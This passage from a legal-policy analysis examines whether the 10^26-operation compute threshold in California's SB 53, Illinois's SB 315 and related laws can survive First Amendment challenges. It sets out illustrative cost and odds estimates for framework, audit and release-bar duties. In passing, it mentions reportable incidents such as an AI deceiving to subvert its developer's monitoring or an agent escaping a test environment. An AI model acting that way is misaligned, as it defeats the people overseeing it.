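xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Its opening brief, summarised in MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), argued that California had asserted only an interest in satisfying consumers' curiosity, and that Bernal had speculated about what the state might someday prove. California replied in July that the law requires facts that help consumers choose between models, which it called "classic commercial speech" in the passage that MLex quotes. On November 18, xAI again asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse the order. The court had published no decision by November 28, as Popular AI (2026),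 in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported.

The disagreement is about who should lose while the evidence is incomplete. In Gonzales v. O Centro (2006), a religious freedom case, the Supreme Court held that whoever bears the burden of proof on an issue at trial also bears it at the preliminary injunction stage. xAI can therefore argue that, if California must justify the law at trial, it must also do so when a developer seeks a preliminary injunction. Under Bernal's approach, the law stays in force while both sides gather evidence.

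The Ninth Circuit's decision could decide the early stages of a case about the compute threshold, because the states have so little on record about 10^26. If the court agrees with xAI, California would need to have compared models above and below the line before anyone sued. If it agrees with Bernal, the state could commission the tests after it was sued. Sokhansanj and Arnold also expect the decision to matter for SB 53 and the RAISE Act because it may determine which standard applies to compelled disclosures about AI.

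### How the number ages

As computing gets cheaper, smaller organisations can afford to cross a fixed compute threshold. SB 1047 paired 10^26 operations with a training cost of $100 million. Suppose that was the actual price in 2024, and that the price of an operation falls by 30% a year. The cost of reaching the threshold after t years is then:

$100 million × 0.7^t

That is about $17 million in 2029 and $2.8 million in 2034. Few organisations can spend $100 million on one model, but many companies and some university laboratories could spend $2.8 million.

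The revenue threshold would keep most of these newcomers out of the upper tier, so falling prices would mainly increase the number of developers that owe the basic transparency report and incident reports. Those duties cost little to meet, but the basic report reveals less about danger than any other duty, so the state would be imposing its least useful requirement on more and more developers.

Better training methods let dangerous models stay below the threshold. A legislature cannot exclude mediocre models and still cover all the dangerous ones just by changing the number. Raising the threshold to 10^27 would exempt many mediocre models but also some efficient, dangerous ones. If the legislature lowered it to 10^25, the law would cover more dangerous models and many more harmless ones. The legislature would eventually need a second criterion, such as test results.

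### Who reviews the definitions

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that a model capable of catastrophic harm may take less compute to train in future, and that compute may not remain the best proxy for risk. SB 53 therefore requires the California Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, with its first report due by January 1, 2027. The department must consider federal, international and other standards, and consult academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies. It may recommend criteria based on what models can do.

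The department can only advise. To satisfy opponents, legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust coverage by regulation. The change reduces the risk that an official will use coverage to punish a critic, but an outdated threshold now stays in force until the legislature acts.

The committee noted that New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, had no comparable review, but the legislature replaced the definition within months, before the law took effect. Illinois's heaviest duties, for frameworks and audits, begin only in January 2028, so legislators have time to reconsider the 10^26 threshold first. All three states wrote that threshold into statute.

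A review requirement helps a state in court because it is evidence that the legislature treated the threshold as provisional. But the reviews can also give a challenger its best evidence. If the department reported for three years in a row that most covered models were harmless, and the legislature did nothing, the state could hardly claim it didn't know.

### Whether a valid law can become invalid

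In Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair (1924), a case about emergency rent control in Washington, D.C., Justice Holmes wrote that a law whose validity depends on certain facts may cease to operate when those facts change. The Court repeated the principle in United States v. Carolene Products (1938). A developer could therefore bring a new challenge in 2030 even if a court had upheld the threshold in 2027.

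It would have to expect resistance. Cable companies lost *Turner II* in 1997, when most households had little alternative to cable. Satellite and internet television later gave viewers more choice, and Cablevision, a cable company, asked the Supreme Court to overrule both Turner decisions. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition* opposed the petition, and the Court declined to hear the case in 2010.

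The D.C. Circuit was more receptive in Comcast v. FCC (2009). It struck down the Federal Communications Commission's readopted 30% limit on cable companies because the agency had not properly accounted for the growth of satellite television. That decision rested on a duty to act reasonably that binds agencies but not legislatures, so a developer challenging a statute would need clearer proof that the facts had changed, such as several years of tests on the same kinds of model.

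### Why a facial challenge is hard

A facial challenge asks a court to invalidate a law as a whole. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court required lower courts hearing such a challenge on First Amendment grounds to work out everything the law applies to, then decide which of those applications are unconstitutional. They may strike the law down only if the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones.

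The first step is easier for a frontier AI law than for the social media laws in Moody because the AI law covers so few developers. A challenge to the thresholds would struggle at the second step. If a framework duty covers 12 developers and is unjustified for three of them, the duty survives because its other nine applications are proper.

A developer could answer that poor tailoring is a defect in the whole law, so a court need not count how many developers the threshold fits badly. The Supreme Court accepted that argument in Bonta, about California's requirement that charities disclose their donors, because the mismatch between the requirement and its purpose was the same for every charity. The argument would be harder to make about a compute threshold, which fits some developers well and others badly.

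The Ninth Circuit's treatment of California's law on children's online safety illustrates the difference. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Signals Mixed Bag for Litigants in NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) reported that, at a hearing in July 2024, the judges suggested they could not analyse many of the law's provisions in a facial challenge. But the following month they blocked the duty to write risk assessments, because it raised the same First Amendment problem for every company. A facial challenge is therefore more promising when it targets what a duty requires rather than which companies it covers.

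### What an as-applied challenge would look like

In an as-applied challenge, a developer asks for protection from the law only in its own situation, so the duty would remain in force for everyone else if it won. Its complaint would identify the model, its training compute, the statements the law forces the developer to make, and the cost of making them. It would also include test results and evidence of what the state had done with the developer's earlier filings. The developer already has most of this information.

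The developer would also have to complain of a problem it actually has. xAI challenged AB 2013 as applied to itself. Because xAI had not alleged that it licensed any systems from other companies, Bernal declined to decide whether the law covers such systems.

A developer can avoid a further obstacle, Albertini's general-effect rule, by challenging the law as applied to a whole class of models. In Doe v. Reed (2010), the Supreme Court said that a claim reaching beyond the plaintiff must meet the standard for a facial challenge, but only to the extent of that reach.

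In the earlier example of 235 covered models, 120 were no more capable than models that had already passed every test. Suppose the duties are justified for only 10 of those 120, but for all of the other 115. A challenge to the whole law would probably fail, because the 110 unjustified applications do not outweigh the 125 justified ones. In a challenge limited to those 120 models, a court would weigh 110 unjustified applications against 10 justified ones, and the developer would have a good chance of winning.

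## Applying the test to three kinds of duty

A compute threshold determines which developers have a duty, but the burden on speech also depends on what the duty requires. The same threshold can therefore be narrowly tailored for one duty and not for another. A state that makes the developer of a harmless model publish a document wastes some of the developer's time, but a state that blocks the model's release suppresses whatever expression the model contains.

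| | Framework and incident reports | Annual audit | Bar on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | California's SB 53, in force | Illinois's SB 315, from 2028 | Hypothetical, based on the vetoed SB 1047 |
| Main burden on speech | Writing about the developer's own procedures and accidents | Publishing an auditor's findings | Silence until the developer has tested the model and added safeguards |
| What the duty attaches to | The company, and each new release | The company, every year | Each model |

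The invented example of 60 covered models from 12 developers shows how the wasted share changes. In it, 45 models are harmless, but only six of those are obviously harmless, and three developers have no dangerous model. We also assume that all 12 developers are above the revenue threshold, and that each of those three developers has at least one model that nobody could have known was harmless without testing it.

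No court has ruled on any of these duties, so the odds below are rough predictions.

### Publishing a framework and reporting incidents

These duties help prevent catastrophes by giving officials and the public information they would otherwise lack. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but it found that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Without the law, a developer could ignore its framework or quietly weaken it. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its framework and, within 30 days of any material change, to publish the new version with a justification. That is probably enough to meet Ward's first requirement, that the state would achieve its interest less effectively without the rule.

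SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, and every kind involves actual harm except deception that subverts a developer's monitoring. An AI agent that escaped from a test environment without hurting anyone might not qualify. The state may therefore receive few reports, but the developer of a harmless model will have almost nothing to file. A report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. Reports are exempt from California's public records law.

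A framework covers a whole company, so the wasted share of the burden depends on how many developers have only harmless models. In the first year of the example, nobody knows which developers those are, so none of the burden is clearly wasted. Once every model from three developers has tested as harmless, the wasted share is 3 out of 12, or 25%. The summaries of risk assessments add little to this, because a developer owes them only when it releases a new or substantially modified model, not for continuing to offer one that has tested as harmless. Summaries of risks from internal use are due every three months by default, but the developer can set another reasonable schedule.

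Dangerous models below the threshold barely weaken the state's case here, because officials can still learn from a report on a covered model what cheaper models will soon be able to do.

A developer's best argument is that California defines catastrophic risk and then makes companies assess their own products in the state's terms. The Ninth Circuit's November 2026 ruling against climate-risk reports supports this argument, which has little to do with the threshold.

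California's best reply is in the part of the same ruling that it won. WilmerHale explains that the court let the state require companies to report their own emissions because the reports were factual, concerned the companies' own operations, and didn't require anyone to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy. An incident report fits that description well. So does most of a framework, because the developer chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards and may redact trade secrets. A summary that predicts whether a model could help someone build a weapon fits less well.

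The obvious alternative is voluntary publication. Morrison Foerster reports that the Ninth Circuit named voluntary reporting as a less burdensome option when it rejected the duty to report suppliers' and customers' emissions. But the court was applying strict scrutiny to that duty. Under intermediate scrutiny, California could answer with its finding that voluntary reports were inconsistent.

If a court applies intermediate scrutiny, the threshold has about a 95% chance of surviving for incident reports and 85% for frameworks. For summaries of risk assessments, the chance is lower, perhaps 60% overall, because a court may well apply strict scrutiny to them. The pending appeal by xAI, now called SpaceXAI, could reduce all three figures. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling for the company would endanger SB 53 and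 the New York and Illinois laws. A spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which opposes the suit, told Transformer that the company's chance of winning was "probably pretty low".

### An annual audit

The law firm Akerman points out that neither California's law nor New York's provides a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. Illinois's audit fills that gap. Without an audit, the public might not learn that a developer had neglected its safeguards until they failed. Illinois should therefore have little trouble with Ward's first question.

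The second question, whether a substantial portion of the burden does nothing for the goal, is harder because an audit measures compliance rather than danger. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the auditor decides whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the framework and transparency duties, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. If none of a developer's models could cause a catastrophe, the auditor mostly confirms that the developer followed its procedures for assessing them. One could argue that nobody knows a model is harmless until someone tests it. That argument supports the first audit, which can check that the tests were real, but gives much less support to a fourth audit of the same models.

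Suppose each audit costs $400,000 per company plus $100,000 for each of its models. For 12 developers and 60 models, the total is:

12 × $0.4 million + 60 × $0.1 million = $10.8 million

In the first year, the only clear waste is the $600,000 spent on the six obviously harmless models, or 6% of the total. A year later, the companies, models and threshold are the same, but tests have cleared all 45 harmless models. The clear waste is now $5.7 million, or 53% of the total. Of that, $4.5 million was spent on those models and $1.2 million was company costs for the three developers that have only harmless models.

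These sums overstate the burden on speech, because most of an audit consists of giving an outsider access to records. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict copying. The burden on speech comes afterwards, when the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report and a summary of the findings on its own website within 30 days of receiving the report. It may therefore have to publish the auditor's criticism of it. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may be more cautious about disclosures that undercut a company's own message than about those that explain how a product works.

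A developer's strongest argument would be that every year it must publish an outsider's criticism of how it handles models that have already tested as harmless. The developer would propose that Illinois require an audit only after a whistleblower's complaint, after an incident, or when a model reaches a danger threshold in the developer's own framework. California lost Bonta partly because it could have requested donor lists only from charities it suspected of wrongdoing.

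Illinois has a good answer to the first two triggers. Fraud usually leaves victims who complain, but a neglected safety procedure may leave no trace until a catastrophe, so an auditor who waits for a complaint could arrive too late. The third trigger is harder to answer. Illinois could say that someone must check whether the developer's tests were honest, but that justifies only a short check of the test results, not a full audit every year.

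Gaps in coverage matter less for audits than for measures against misuse. An attacker can switch to a model the law doesn't cover, but checking one company's promises is useful even if another company has made none. It would also be difficult to claim that the state was targeting particular companies for their opinions, since LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House, with sponsors from both parties.

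Under intermediate scrutiny, the audit has about an 80% chance of surviving in its first two years, and the duty to publish the report about 70%. If tests keep finding many models harmless and Illinois still audits their developers in full, the odds for both could fall to about even by the early 2030s. These estimates are less certain than those for frameworks, because no Illinois audit has taken place and nobody knows what one will cost or find. The state's emergency management agency must report to the legislature by January 1, 2029, with any recommended changes to the law, so legislators will have a chance to narrow the duty before the problem becomes serious.

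### A bar on release

SB 1047 would have gone further than either law. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces the bill. Before releasing a model above the bill's thresholds, or using it for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance, a developer had to:

1. assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon;
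2. keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests;
3. take reasonable care to add safeguards against such harm; and
4. take reasonable care to ensure that people could trace the model's actions, and any resulting harm, back to it.

The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The attorney general could sue for an injunction. A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety carried a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, and up to 30% for later violations. If that compute cost $100 million, the limits would be $10 million and $30 million.

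The bill let developers judge the risk themselves and release a model without the state's permission. They then had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance within 30 days after release. A legislature that wanted more certainty could keep the same threshold but require developers to show their safeguards to an official and wait for approval, which would burden speech very differently.

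A release bar is the duty most clearly connected to the state's interest. It can prevent the release of a dangerous model, while a framework leaves that decision to the developer and an audit may find the mistake a year later. The state can also explain why it acted before a disaster. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or make mitigation impossible if capabilities suddenly advanced.

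To measure the burden, suppose that testing takes one month for every model. Under SB 1047's design, developers can then release the 45 harmless models but spend another three months adding safeguards to the 15 dangerous ones. The total delay is 105 model-months, with 60 for testing and 45 for safeguards. The only clear waste is the month spent testing each of the six obviously harmless models, which is 6 of the 105 model-months, or again about 6%.

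If an official must also approve each model, and this review takes three months regardless of the test result, all 60 models wait four months, or 240 model-months in total. The six obviously harmless models account for 24 of these, and the review of the 39 models that passed their tests accounts for another 117. That means 141 of the 240 model-months, or 59%, are wasted.

Mistakes also do much more harm under a bar. If tests wrongly flag five of the 45 harmless models as dangerous, a framework duty might lead their developers to add unnecessary safeguards and publish a misleading summary. Under a bar, those five models, a quarter of the 20 flagged, may never reach the public. A cautious developer might withhold even more models, because "unreasonable risk" is a vague standard and the penalties are large.

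A developer could also object that a requirement of official approval is a prior restraint, because it would let officials forbid speech, which the officials in Ward had no authority to do. In Bernstein v. Department of Justice (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that requiring a federal license to export encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding, but a developer would still quote its reasoning.

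A state would rely on Thomas v. Chicago Park District (2002), where the Supreme Court upheld a permit requirement for park events with more than 50 people. Officials could refuse a permit only on listed grounds unrelated to what anyone planned to say, and courts could review the refusal. The grounds for barring an AI model's release are harder to describe as unrelated to speech. SB 1047's definition of critical harm included damage from a model "providing precise instructions" for a cyberattack, so an official applying it would have to consider what the model tells people.

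The gaps in coverage are also more serious here. If anyone can download an equally capable model that falls below the threshold, keeping a covered model off the market does little to stop an attacker. The need for early warning cannot justify the bar, since a state can get warnings from reports without stopping a release. The state could still argue that the bar delays the newest abilities by several months and reduces the number of models that might escape control.

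A challenger's best example of a less restrictive law would be SB 53, which California passed after the veto. McCullen, the case about buffer zones at abortion clinics, requires a state to explain why less restrictive measures would not work, and three states now regulate frontier developers without barring release. The state could best reply that these laws reveal dangers but do not necessarily stop them, and that it need not choose a weaker measure. That reply would be much stronger if a developer had published an alarming risk assessment and released the model anyway.

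If a court treats releasing a model as protected expression and applies intermediate scrutiny, a bar on release like SB 1047's has perhaps a 45% chance of surviving. This is the least certain of the forecasts. An approval requirement with clear standards, short deadlines and prompt judicial review might have a 25% chance. Without those limits, it would almost certainly fail.

This ranking would reverse if a court held that the First Amendment protects neither a model's parameters nor its outputs. The only free speech claims left would be those about compelled publication, so a bar on release would become the easiest of the three duties to defend.

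### How long a clean test lasts

The figures above depend on the assumption that a model that tests as harmless stays harmless, which a state would dispute. If a clean test result doesn't reliably show that a model will stay harmless, the state still doesn't know which of the 39 models are harmless, and only the burden on the six obviously harmless ones is clearly wasted. The first two rows of the table describe the second year, and the third describes the period before release.

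| Duty | Ends after a clean test | Continues after a clean test | Continues, and clean tests are unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Annual audit | 0% | 53% | 6% |
| Release bar with official approval | 6% | 59% | 10% |

The audit would probably fail Ward's second question at 53% and pass at 6%. The outcome of a lawsuit over the audit could therefore depend more on expert testimony about testing than on the choice of 10^26 as the compute threshold.

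A developer would call the state's position inconsistent, because the state requires risk assessments but refuses to trust the results. The state can answer that a test can prove a dangerous ability exists but a poor test may miss one that does. This distinction is sensible, but the state would need evidence for it. It would have a good reason to continue the duties if it repeated the tests a year later and a tenth of the cleared models failed, but not if none of them failed for several years.

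The approval requirement would still be constitutionally vulnerable at 10%, because its main weakness is that it lets officials forbid speech, and more reliable evidence about danger would not change that.

### Drafting choices that improve the odds

A temporary exemption for models with clean tests would help a state most. California and Illinois already require a large developer to describe how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to need a new report, so a legislature could use those criteria to decide when the exemption ends. The developer would still have to report incidents. In the second year of the example, the exemption would cut audit costs from $10.8 million to $5.1 million without ending the audit of any model known to be dangerous.

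Heavier duties need a criterion besides compute. SB 1047 had one. Its compute threshold determined only which developers had to assess their models, and its prohibition applied only to models that posed an unreasonable risk. A state could similarly reserve full audits for developers whose models reach a danger threshold and require only a check of test results for the rest.

The legislature should also explain its choice of threshold. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the bill's compute threshold every year by regulation, taking into account how much compute went into models that were reasonably likely to cause critical harm. None of the three enacted laws ties the threshold to evidence in this way. A disadvantage is that the agency would gain discretion over who is covered, although the bill also required approval from a nine-member board. A legislature could keep control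 of the threshold and still order an agency to study that evidence.

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators writing duties to publish to ask for facts instead of judgments, connect the disclosures to the product, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. A state could ask which tests a developer ran, what they found and what safeguards it added, without asking for its general opinion on whether the model is safe. Officials would lose some useful analysis, but a court would be less likely to apply strict scrutiny.

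Each duty should be able to survive without the others. After the Ninth Circuit found one part of California's emissions law likely unconstitutional, it sent the case back for a trial judge to decide whether the rest could remain in force. LegiScan's summary of SB 315 lists a severability provision, which tells courts to keep the valid parts of a law if they strike down the rest. Such a provision is especially useful when a law combines incident reports, which are easy to defend, with a requirement to publish an auditor's criticism.

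A state can also avoid duplicating federal rules. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting. Illinois does the same for its wider duties if the federal rule also requires equivalent audits. These clauses reduce the burden without reducing safety and weaken a developer's complaint that it must report the same facts repeatedly.

### Errors each side tends to make

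Under Albertini, the air base case, developers need to identify a whole class of harmless models. They are likely to start with proof that their own model is harmless, which makes a complaint more compelling but doesn't meet that requirement.

A developer's argument is easier to defend if it counts as waste only the burden that continued after the tests, rather than every model that turned out to be harmless (75% in the example).

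An alternative that covers more speakers does not help challengers under McCullen, though some will propose one, such as a capability test for every model.

To justify the threshold, a state needs evidence about how dangerous the models above it are. The most common mistake would be to defend the number by saying that it covers frontier models. That is circular, because the statutes define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

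States may also rely too heavily on how few companies they regulate. A short list makes it easier to argue that the state has singled those companies out.

If a state wins a case about frameworks, the court will have decided only that the threshold fits a duty to describe safety procedures. A legislature that later bars release at the same threshold will need new evidence that models above 10^26 operations are dangerous enough to justify keeping them from the public.
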